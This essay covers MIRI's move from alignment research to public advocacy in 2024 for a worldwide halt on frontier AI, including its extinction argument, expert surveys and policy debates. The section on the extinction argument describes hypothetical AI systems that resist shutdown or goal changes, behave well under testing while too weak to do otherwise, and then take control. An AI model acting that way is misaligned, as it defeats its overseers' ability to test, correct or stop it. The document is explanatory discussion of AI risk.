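# MIRI's 2024 communications strategy: plain speech about extinction in pursuit of a halt to frontier AI

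## MIRI, extinction risk and the vocabulary of political advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that has worked since 2000 on AI systems more intelligent than people. For much of that time its staff did technical research and spoke mainly to other technical people. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), published in May, gives MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors.

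Research institutes often publish policy advice, usually as a by-product of their research. MIRI proposed to put the advice ahead of the research, in support of a very large political demand. As recently as December 2019, it had described itself to donors as "a CS/math research group" (MIRI, 2019). Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research programme, disagreed with the change in a footnote to the January announcement, writing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

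MIRI made the decision because it had lost hope, over about twenty years, that technical work would make advanced AI safe in time, and because it had then gained some hope, after the events of 2023, that governments might act.

### From acceleration to alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now known as alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The change was probably more gradual than that date suggests. Timelines' online *Timeline of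 Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as early as 2001, and "Friendly AI" was the institute's early name for an aligned system.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute put much of its effort into public outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that became the meeting place of what its members call the rationality community. The institute then sold the conference, took its present name in January 2013, and published a new strategy that April. In it, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and more into mathematics. It doubted that further outreach would achieve much, and it thought that two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, could speak with more prestige.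 Eleven years later it reached the opposite conclusion about who was best placed to speak, arguing that plenty of groups were now talking about AI but few were doing so candidly.

Part of the case for mathematics was that a mathematician can take up a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's worries about the future. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of its being posted. One of the early problems concerned an AI that may rewrite itself, but only into a version that it can prove to be safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old version has to be able to rely on those proofs. If both reason within the same formal system, the old version must prove that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this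 about itself. MIRI's researchers called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and spent years looking for ways around it.

MIRI acted on the new priorities quickly. According to its *2013 in Review*, it produced about as much public technical research that year as in all previous years combined. Its *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* cut outreach further and left most of it to the university centres, the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

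In 2017 MIRI opened a second line of research, heavier on engineering and mostly unpublished. Modern AI developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes a great many small automatic adjustments until the network performs well. MIRI hoped to find other foundations for AI that would make alignment easier. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) reported the view of Nate Soares, then its executive director, that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and some colleagues still hoped to rescue parts of the work. But he thought the field was working to a deadline and that MIRI was moving too slowly to meet it. MIRI's research leaders were just as pessimistic about most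 of the alignment proposals from other groups, so they had no obvious programme to join.

They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale, debating with other researchers and writing down their views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim", in a passage that MIRI later quoted, and added that he saw no way out through hard work alone. His June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* listed his reasons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) When he called alignment lethally difficult there, he meant that researchers would fail to meet even standards far lower than a mathematical proof of safety or an exact match between an AI's values and human ones.

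### The argument for extinction

MIRI first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because brains have limits that computers do not share. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. AI that can do AI research could also speed up its own improvement. MIRI expects the result to be superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all kinds of thinking, including science, strategy and persuasion.

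Such a system would very probably be goal-directed. MIRI uses this term for a system that keeps steering events towards a particular outcome and adapts when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does on a chessboard. The term doesn't imply feelings or desires. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects in the world, which takes the same persistence. But a capable system that persists in this way also has reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal, because either would make it less likely to reach its current goal, almost whatever that goal is.

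MIRI grants that none of this would be dangerous if the goals were good ones, so its argument depends most on the claim that present training methods do not reliably instil the goals developers want. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different internal goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led people to good nutrition until they could invent junk food. Testing does not settle whether a system's goals are good, because a system with bad goals could behave well while it was too weak to get away with anything else. Developers would learn whether they had succeeded only when the system had a real chance to take control, and MIRI expects no second attempt after a failure.

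The last step in the argument is about resources. Energy, matter and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any goal. Humans need some of the same resources and could interfere, for instance by building a rival system. A superintelligence would therefore not have to hate people to kill them. MIRI compares humans to crabgrass on a construction site. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* states the conclusion: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies."

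Without an aggressive policy response in the near term, MIRI's research leaders would put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%".

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys give far lower figures. The largest published survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), reached 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023, it asked them to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run results for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Three more direct questions about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had median answers of 5% or 10%. Of the respondents, 68% thought good results were more likely than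 bad ones. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, forecasters with strong track records gave a lower median, 0.38%, for extinction from AI by 2100.

These numbers are not all comparable, because MIRI's 90% is conditional on governments doing nothing drastic and the survey's estimates are not. Grace and colleagues also caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Individual estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%. Figures given for the same person can also differ greatly. The list has Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at 10–20%, while MIRI quotes him once at 10% within twenty years and once, in April 2024, at more than 50%.

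Still, differences in wording cannot explain the whole gap between 5% and 90%. MIRI's near-certainty puts it in a small minority of the field, but many researchers share its worry. Between 38% and 51% of the respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In September 2026, CBS News (2026) reported a figure above 10% from a leading researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies building frontier AI. Opinion on the pace of development may also have shifted. In 2023, 35% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different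 questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

### The vocabulary of political advocacy

An organisation that wants governments to act on such an argument has to decide how much of it to state publicly. MIRI's 2024 documents discuss that decision in the language of political campaigning.

The Overton window is the range of policies that people can discuss in mainstream politics without seeming extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst who developed the idea in the 1990s. For example, a politician who proposed banning smoking in bars in 1970 would have looked like a crank. By the early 2000s, legislatures were debating such bans as ordinary public health measures, and many passed them. The proposal had hardly changed, but more people could support it without embarrassment. A policy inside the window can still lose a vote. MIRI wanted its own measures in the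 window because it thought having them under discussion would help, even if they were not universally popular.

Inside-game advocacy treats the Overton window as fixed for now and seeks influence through access, credibility, coalitions and demands that officials or companies already find acceptable. In 1970, an opponent of smoking using this approach would have asked for a few non-smoking tables, won them, and come back later with a reputation for being reasonable. The method has produced a good deal of ordinary legislation. Its weakness is that the demand may shrink until it no longer solves the problem, and advocates who have called a small measure sensible may find it awkward to explain that only a large one will work. Several people urged this approach on Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, during her first year. They advised her to be pragmatic, stay well within the window,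 and build credibility rather than risk it by sounding strange. MIRI declined the advice because it expected most laws meant to keep humanity alive to be weakened by compromise until they no longer worked.

A theory of change is the series of steps by which an organisation expects its work to bring about its goal. Writing the steps down helps show which one is weakest. In its research years, MIRI's theory was roughly that mathematicians would solve the central problems of alignment, the builders of advanced AI would adopt the solutions, and the first superintelligence would then be safe. By the end of 2020, MIRI had lost confidence in the first step. In the theory it adopted in 2024, policymakers, their advisers and the public come to understand the danger, governments then pass and enforce laws strong enough to meet it, and development stops until someone knows how to continue safely.

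US tax law limits how a charity may pursue such a chain. MIRI has held charitable status since 2001 under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts an organisation from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, a charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and lobbying may not form a substantial part of its activities. Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to contact them. An email asking readers to call their senators about a named bill therefore counts as lobbying, while a book explaining why AI is dangerous does not.

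Because "substantial" is vague, the law lets most charities opt for a fixed limit on lobbying spending instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends in a year, with the rate falling in steps to 5% of spending above $1.5 million, and it is capped at $1 million. A charity spending $7.4 million, about what MIRI spent in 2020, could spend roughly $520,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to appeals to the public. In 2024 MIRI said that its status limited it somewhat and that it worked closely with organisations whose legal form left them freer to advocate. The rules can't have restricted MIRI much before 2023, because its outreach went mostly to people who might do technical work on alignment, and it still placed much more hope in a technical solution than in any agreement between governments.

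## How the events of 2023 changed MIRI's leadership and priorities

At the start of 2023, Yudkowsky was on sabbatical from MIRI, burned out after two decades of work on AI alignment, and had no political plan. He had time for podcasts, and in February he appeared on Bankless, a show about cryptocurrency. The hosts wanted to discuss ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, and then what AI would mean for their industry. He told them that ChatGPT was too weak to be dangerous. But he expected companies to build a superintelligence before anyone knew how to align one, and he thought it would then kill everyone. The hosts dropped the rest of their agenda. One of them, Ryan Sean Adams, recorded an introduction telling people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis.

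Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic about politics than about research. He said that any hope probably lay in a technical solution, and that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the technical problem. He compared AI to a laundry detergent that yields gold until the pile gets too large, and then sets fire to the atmosphere. If scientists could calculate the fatal size, governments might agree to forbid it. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, so he did not know how anyone would convince politicians, or how a ban would hold if one country wanted the gold. He thought the interview itself would probably do more harm than good.

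### The TIME article

About five weeks later, Yudkowsky made a political demand anyway. The Future of Life Institute had released an open letter whose signers asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 29 March, TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's response. He respected the signers and thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he had not signed because he believed they understated the danger and asked for too little.

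He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) used for training and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He might have made an exception for AI that worked only on biology and was not trained on internet text, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated the rule at all.

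The passage on enforcement was the most controversial. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some people took this as a call for nuclear attacks on countries that refused to sign. Within two days he clarified that members should destroy the datacentre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but that he opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. He conceded that treaties usually bind only their signatories and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He thought countries should announce in advance what would make them use force, since vagueness about this had helped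 to start both world wars.

Duleba, who had helped edit the article before she joined MIRI, later called the wording of the airstrike sentence a mistake. MIRI had not foreseen how people would receive it, and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had. People disagreed about what the sentence meant even though it was very blunt, which was an early lesson for an organisation about to commit itself to blunt language.

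Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the proposal. In an interview the day after publication, he said he had written the article because friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry, when they first heard of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He had always assumed that stopping had no popular support. After hearing otherwise, he thought it would be foolish not to say what ought to be done. Nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem.

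The reception surprised MIRI. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and it came up at a White House press briefing. The traffic doesn't separate readers who agreed from those who had heard about the airstrikes. Some ordinary readers' reactions are recorded in the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a set of excerpts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. One member sent the article to four friends with no connection to the movement or to AI. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted that experts took the possibility seriously, and favoured slowing down drastically. Another found the article overwrought and thought the argument had missing links, but still wanted safeguards. The member had picked these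 friends for being smart and reasonable, so their reactions are weak evidence of what the public thought. Other forum members feared that the article would alienate people who might have supported milder measures.

### Warnings from scientists and company heads

Hinton's research underlies modern AI, so he was harder to dismiss as a man with a fixed idea than Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for twenty years. Hinton left Google in early May 2023, and Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he wanted researchers to slow development until they could control the technology, and that he thought some kind of global regulation might be necessary. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award,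 computing's highest honour, with Hinton, had already signed the six-month letter.

On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The signers called for the world to make it "a global priority" to keep AI from wiping out humanity, and classed the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. *Statement on AI Extinction* also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and in it the organisers said they hoped to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window.

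The heads of the three companies leading frontier AI development had now signed a statement that used the word "extinction". This was a large change for anyone who had spent years hearing that the subject was science fiction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that many of the signers had not signed the earlier letter, and that Altman had criticised it for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The new statement was only 22 words long and did not mention a pause, so company heads could sign it and keep training larger models. MIRI still judged the statements by Hinton and Bengio "pivotal", and grouped the one-sentence statement with them as evidence that people, including those in machine learning, had begun to take extinction more seriously.

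### A new chief executive

In October 2023, MIRI announced that it had new leadership, that it had turned towards broad public communication, and that technical research was no longer its top priority. Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. He had joined in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering, and had run much of the organisation day to day. Soares, who had led MIRI as executive director (a post MIRI later also described as CEO), became president. He kept his board seat and a central role in setting strategy.

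Yudkowsky became chair of the board, replacing Edwin Evans, who stayed on as a member. MIRI said the title would better reflect "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategic direction. The three men disagreed about which technical research looked most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget for research he chose, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organisation. MIRI also hired two senior managers, Thiergart for research and Duleba for communications. Duleba had managed large engineering teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor.

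The events of 2023 determined what MIRI's new chief executive had to do, but they do not seem to have been why MIRI picked him. MIRI began trying out Bourgon in the job in February, before the TIME article appeared, and made the change official in June. Soares described it as largely formal recognition of an existing arrangement. He also said that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had seen few hopeful paths. Public awareness of AI had since opened up social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.

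### The Senate forum

Bourgon made the argument in Washington on 6 December, at the eighth AI Insight Forum, which dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, ran the forums with senators of both parties. His office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bourgon among the participants, along with Bengio and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

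In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that current systems posed no existential threat, but that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He then proposed many ordinary policy measures, including a new federal office to license frontier development. Until it existed, companies would test their systems for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which might gain the power to stop a project in a national security emergency. He also asked Congress to clarify who is liable for damage, set up a registry of advanced chips and fund better enforcement of export controls.

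Beyond these smaller measures, Bourgon described a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it on their territory until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. They would restrict advanced hardware to a small number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. This goal was similar to the one in Yudkowsky's TIME article, but Bourgon left out the airstrikes and presented the smaller measures as steps toward the goal, which Yudkowsky had not done.

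Schumer opened the session by asking the participants for their p(doom), slang for the probability a person gives to AI ending in disaster for humanity. Bourgon recalled in the January update that senators and their staff took notes, a level of interest MIRI would not have predicted at the beginning of the year. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) quoted an unnamed participant who found the question "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one. Schumer would not reveal his own number, but he told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* also reported disagreement among the participants, some of whom doubted that AI smarter than the average person would arrive soon.

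The senators came away from the day far from supporting a halt. In the *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer suggested that competition among open-source developers, who publish their systems for others to use and modify, could help advance safety, provided the leading companies changed how they built their models. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had called opening up the technology nearly the worst possible response. After a second forum that afternoon, on national security, Schumer said there was agreement on the need for more investment in military AI.

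### The January 2024 update

Bourgon's January 2024 update set out three objectives. In policy, MIRI wanted to raise the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the subject far better and could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. In communications, mainly as a means to the policy goal, it would explain its views to a broad audience, especially where open discussion would make an unfamiliar idea seem normal. Research came third, and MIRI would still fund alignment work as well as research that supported the other two objectives.

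MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humans should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of ability. They thought it better to find ways to make humans smarter first and leave alignment to those smarter humans.

MIRI reordered its priorities because it had changed its mind about two things. First, it had lost even more hope in technical work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying system with few or no new ideas. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI thought that alignment research had made little progress by comparison, and that much of it avoided the hardest parts of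 the problem.

The second change was that MIRI became more hopeful about persuasion, though on thinner evidence. MIRI credited "the moderate success" of its own communications. But 2023 was the first full year of ChatGPT, when any article on AI could find readers, and MIRI itself named the chatbot's release as one reason the Overton window had shifted. Nobody could tell from that year alone how much of the interest Yudkowsky had created, or whether it would last once the novelty wore off. Interest in the danger was also not the same as support for closing down an industry, which MIRI wanted and which visits to a web page, a sentence about priorities and a senator's question do not measure.

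The events of 2023 largely refuted the belief that outsiders would laugh at warnings of extinction from AI. MIRI had spent most of the previous decade addressing technical people, so even modest evidence that others would listen mattered. MIRI did not claim much more than this. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to do so. A plan can become the best option while remaining unlikely to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and that a good year raises the odds of a treaty from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200. Switching to the treaty is then correct, even though it will almost certainly fail.

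The ranking depends just as much on the low number for research, which several people who replied to the update disputed. One argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody would solve the problem in the next ten years. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that it was unnecessary. Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident that nobody could. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, which he considered ample reason for a pause. But he feared that if MIRI based its public message on the problem's difficulty and researchers then appeared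 to make progress, it would lose its credibility and discredit others calling for a pause.

MIRI had a fallback in case governments would not agree to a halt, which it called an off-switch. This meant the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decided that they must. MIRI also thought that policy work could still help after governments had refused a halt, because a serious AI disaster that did not end humanity might make voters and officials who had ignored the danger want to act at once. A government can pass an emergency law in days, but it needs much longer to find out who owns the advanced chips or to work out how to inspect a datacentre in another country, so it would help if officials had done that work beforehand. Several of Bourgon's requests to the Senate were for this kind of preparation, including the chip registry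 and the research into ways of verifying what a cluster is doing.

On Bankless, Yudkowsky had given reasons to doubt this. He expected a superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker systems had killed a million people, so a smaller warning disaster was possible but not certain. He also doubted that governments would learn the right lesson from one. Covid had killed about a million Americans, and he saw little sign of preparation for the next pandemic. He thought that if many self-driving cars crashed, legislators would write rules that had no effect on the development of superintelligence. Preparation partly addresses this second concern, because a government that already has a suitable proposal is less likely to adopt an unsuitable one.

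### Thiergart's dissent

Thiergart, who had worked in machine learning laboratories and startups before joining MIRI, explained her objection in a footnote to the update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more people for empirical work. She wrote that the research should shift towards technical questions that regulators needed answered, and gave safety standards as her main example. If a law is to require that an AI system be safe, someone has to decide what to measure and show that the measure is valid. She thought this problem deserved priority for at least the next one to two years, and she wanted organisations outside the AI companies to help produce that knowledge so that it did not come from the companies alone.

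She also thought MIRI was addressing the wrong people first. Its public case relied on philosophical argument, but she believed there was a more serious lack of technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that would persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories. MIRI was perhaps uniquely able to supply these. She expected more from influencing the laboratories and building consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

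Thiergart's view and Bourgon's rest on different guesses about who can stop the race. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but saw no point in quitting, since others would carry on without them. If he was right, convincing one more laboratory head would achieve little without a law that bound them all. In May 2023, three company heads signed a statement accepting that extinction was a serious risk, yet their companies kept building, which fits his account. On the other hand, a legislator who hears that half the experts are unconvinced has an easy reason to wait, and experts at the Senate forum had been divided in this way. Bourgon might have needed Thiergart's consensus to get the law he wanted.

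She had hoped that MIRI would also draw on its experience in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, but the agent foundations team left MIRI later in 2024. MIRI did produce some of the policy research she had asked for. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out questions for the American national security community and AI governance specialists to answer in preparation for international agreements and a working off-switch.

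## The May 2024 strategy: how plain speech was meant to produce a halt

Thiergart doubted that public argument would bring strong regulation within a few years. In the communications strategy that MIRI published on 29 May 2024, Duleba explained how MIRI thought it could. MIRI feared that compromise would weaken any safety law, and Duleba argued that politicians would protect the law's most important parts only if they understood its purpose. The communications team therefore concentrated on what policymakers believed and left the details of policy to Thiergart's governance staff.

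The plan amounts to five steps:

1. MIRI's candid material reaches policymakers, the people who advise them and the general public.
2. Those people come to believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.
3. Their belief creates the political will for drastic laws.
4. The major powers agree to a halt and enforce it.
5. Researchers use the time gained to find a way of making advanced AI safe.

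Duleba had a good deal to say about the first two steps and very little about the last two.

### Reaching policymakers and the public

MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. But Duleba thought aiming only at them would be expensive and probably not enough, because some of them cannot check MIRI's claims and will ask advisers. MIRI hoped to convince some of those advisers, especially people with a national security background who were used to thinking carefully about risk. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. Duleba also wanted to keep talking to highly technical people, because they made the most committed advocates and only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

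Proceeding without the support of most experts is risky. An official who hears MIRI's case and then asks five AI researchers may well learn that most of them put the risk closer to 5% than to 90%. Duleba did not explain why the official should then side with MIRI.

She divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content stays useful for years, as a website or a book does. Wave content responds to the news and people soon forget it, like most interviews and social media posts. (Marketers usually call durable material "evergreen". Duleba told a reader that she had been having stress dreams about drowning in the news cycle, and wanted a word that went with "wave".)

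Imagine a nurse who has never given AI much thought. She hears someone from MIRI on a talk show, finds the claim alarming and looks MIRI up that evening. She reads the basic argument on the website. If she wants more, she can read the short book for general readers that MIRI was then considering, and a long online reference that covers objections the book had no room for. She signs up for the newsletter, which Duleba counted as wave content, and it regularly reminds her of the subject. Duleba asked readers who already accepted the argument to talk to their friends and families about it and to vote with it in mind, and in time the nurse might do the same.

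Drawing this cycle helped MIRI see where it was losing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people watch the talk show, 1% of them visit the website, a tenth of those visitors read to the end, and a fifth of those readers subscribe. MIRI gains 20 subscribers. A clearer website that kept three times as many visitors to the end would bring in 60, and the improvement would carry over to every later interview. Duleba wanted to begin with rock content because she thought work on it would bring the most benefit over time. She also had little wave content to offer. When a reader asked what the team had produced so far in 2024, she named the monthly newsletter and admitted that MIRI was turning down most press requests.

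MIRI decided not to invest in protests, because Duleba thought they did not suit its strengths and other groups were making progress with them. Some staff still took part as individuals. MIRI also decided not to focus on building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others were already doing that work and nobody could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most until it was too late.

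MIRI also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. It already had more work for him than he had the time, energy and endurance to do, and Duleba expected public interest in AI to raise his profile anyway. She wanted other people to represent MIRI in public and was prepared to invest heavily in a new spokesperson if she found the right one.

These choices left a gap between voters and legislators, because MIRI would inform people but not organise them, and tax law limited its lobbying. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where MIRI also posted the strategy, suggested that MIRI might build passive public support, while PauseAI and similar groups built active support and another group, ControlAI, lobbied. MIRI's plan therefore depended on organisations it did not run.

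Readers also asked how the material would reach officials. One warned that people who work on national security are busy, and often read only what bears directly on their work or comes from someone they respect. Duleba answered that MIRI was recruiting test readers from its intended audiences and that her team would leave most of the delivery to others, but she preferred not to say more. When the same reader asked how she would measure success, she replied that the only measure that mattered was whether humanity survived. For the rest of 2024, she hoped for faster writing, more interviews, a growing audience for the new website, and reports that MIRI's material had helped other people in conversations about policy. Apart from the last, these measure how much MIRI produces and how many people see it, both of which can increase without changing how legislators vote.

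### Three reasons for speaking bluntly

Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. Shifting the window means getting people used to one modest measure and then to a slightly bolder one, whereas MIRI wanted officials to start discussing a worldwide shutdown straight away. The people who had urged Duleba to be diplomatic were worried about what MIRI's circle calls "weirdness points", the limited credibility that a speaker uses up with each strange-sounding claim. She thought these advisers meant well but assumed MIRI was naive about politics, when in fact it had considered the alternatives and chosen to be blunt.

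She gave three reasons, the first being that no one else was doing it. Many organisations were already building coalitions and trading concessions. She wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public. This is a reasonable case for having one candid organisation, even if candour would be a poor policy for all of them. A reader who knew the policy world backed her up, saying that many American policymakers had heard that AI might help someone make a biological weapon but had not heard clear arguments about AI taking control. Still, outsiders cannot check how many people privately agreed with MIRI. It may also be that no one else was doing it because those who had tried got nowhere.

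Duleba also believed that audiences had grown numb to political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. MIRI had opted out of what she called kayfabe, a wrestling term for the pretence that staged fights are real. She offered no evidence about how audiences respond to bluntness, and MIRI's writers found it hard to show they were sincere. In December 2024 one of them, a former English teacher named Mitch, described the difficulty in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. When the team wrote engagingly, it feared readers would suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives. Dense, precise prose would avoid that suspicion, but many of the people MIRI wanted to reach would not work through it.

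Duleba thought the most important reason was probably the size of the demand. It would be absurd to close down a huge industry because of biased hiring software or faked videos. Legislators who have heard only about moderate harms will support moderate rules, and an advocate who then asks for a worldwide shutdown has given them no grounds for one. This argument should convince anyone who wants a halt that they will have to describe the full danger at some point, but it doesn't show that doing so will persuade people or that it has to come first.

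Some readers asked why MIRI expected outspokenness to work better than the caution that political experts recommend. MIRI repeated that people automatically discount political speech. One reader replied that the experts presumably know this and recommend caution anyway, and that a blunt message might cause a backlash or turn AI into a partisan issue. Someone at MIRI answered that caution suits campaigns with years to build connections and goodwill, whereas AI required several countries to take drastic action unusually fast. The reader thought there was more time, expecting powerful AI to arrive later than MIRI did, and considered disaster less likely. The reader also saw more reason to be careful because AI was not yet a partisan issue and a clumsy campaign could make it one.

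Duleba accepted that officials might ignore MIRI or stop inviting its staff to meetings in the short term, but MIRI would keep its reputation for honesty, which she thought would be worth more in the end. She added that MIRI was new to this kind of work and had very likely made some mistakes. The bet on reputation is in tension with MIRI's view that little time is left. If superintelligence could arrive within ten years, two or three years without access to officials would be a large part of the time available.

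The argument itself may also fail to persuade, however candidly MIRI states it. One reader, who put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10–20%, complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made hardly any distinctive predictions that people could check before the disaster. Others answered that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can foresee Stockfish's moves in a chess game, but it will certainly beat a human. Another reader thought MIRI should still be able to make checkable predictions, because an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. Another reply was that MIRI's theory and its rivals might predict the same events until it was too late to act. If so, policymakers will have to decide without a decisive test. MIRI had also chosen not to supply demonstrations that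 might have made the danger easier to picture.

### Whether belief would produce drastic laws

Duleba's boldest claim was that policymakers would adopt and uphold sufficiently strict rules "if and only if they come to understand this central truth". She meant that AI smarter than humans and pursuing the wrong goals will kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children, a claim several readers thought was too strong. In her remarks about compromise, she argued that governments will pass weak laws if they lack this understanding, but she gave no argument that having it would lead them to pass strong ones.

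One reader suggested that MIRI put some of its case in terms of other worries people had about AI, including lost work, copyright, impersonation and privacy. Legislators who have never thought about extinction could pass strict laws because voters fear for their jobs, but laws based on these worries would mostly restrict how people use AI. A legislator who wants to protect accountants may forbid firms to replace them with software, but protecting accountants is no reason to stop a military laboratory from training a more powerful model and keeping it secret. The legislator might also stop supporting the law once the accountants had other jobs, and MIRI needs a halt that lasts until scientists know how to proceed safely.

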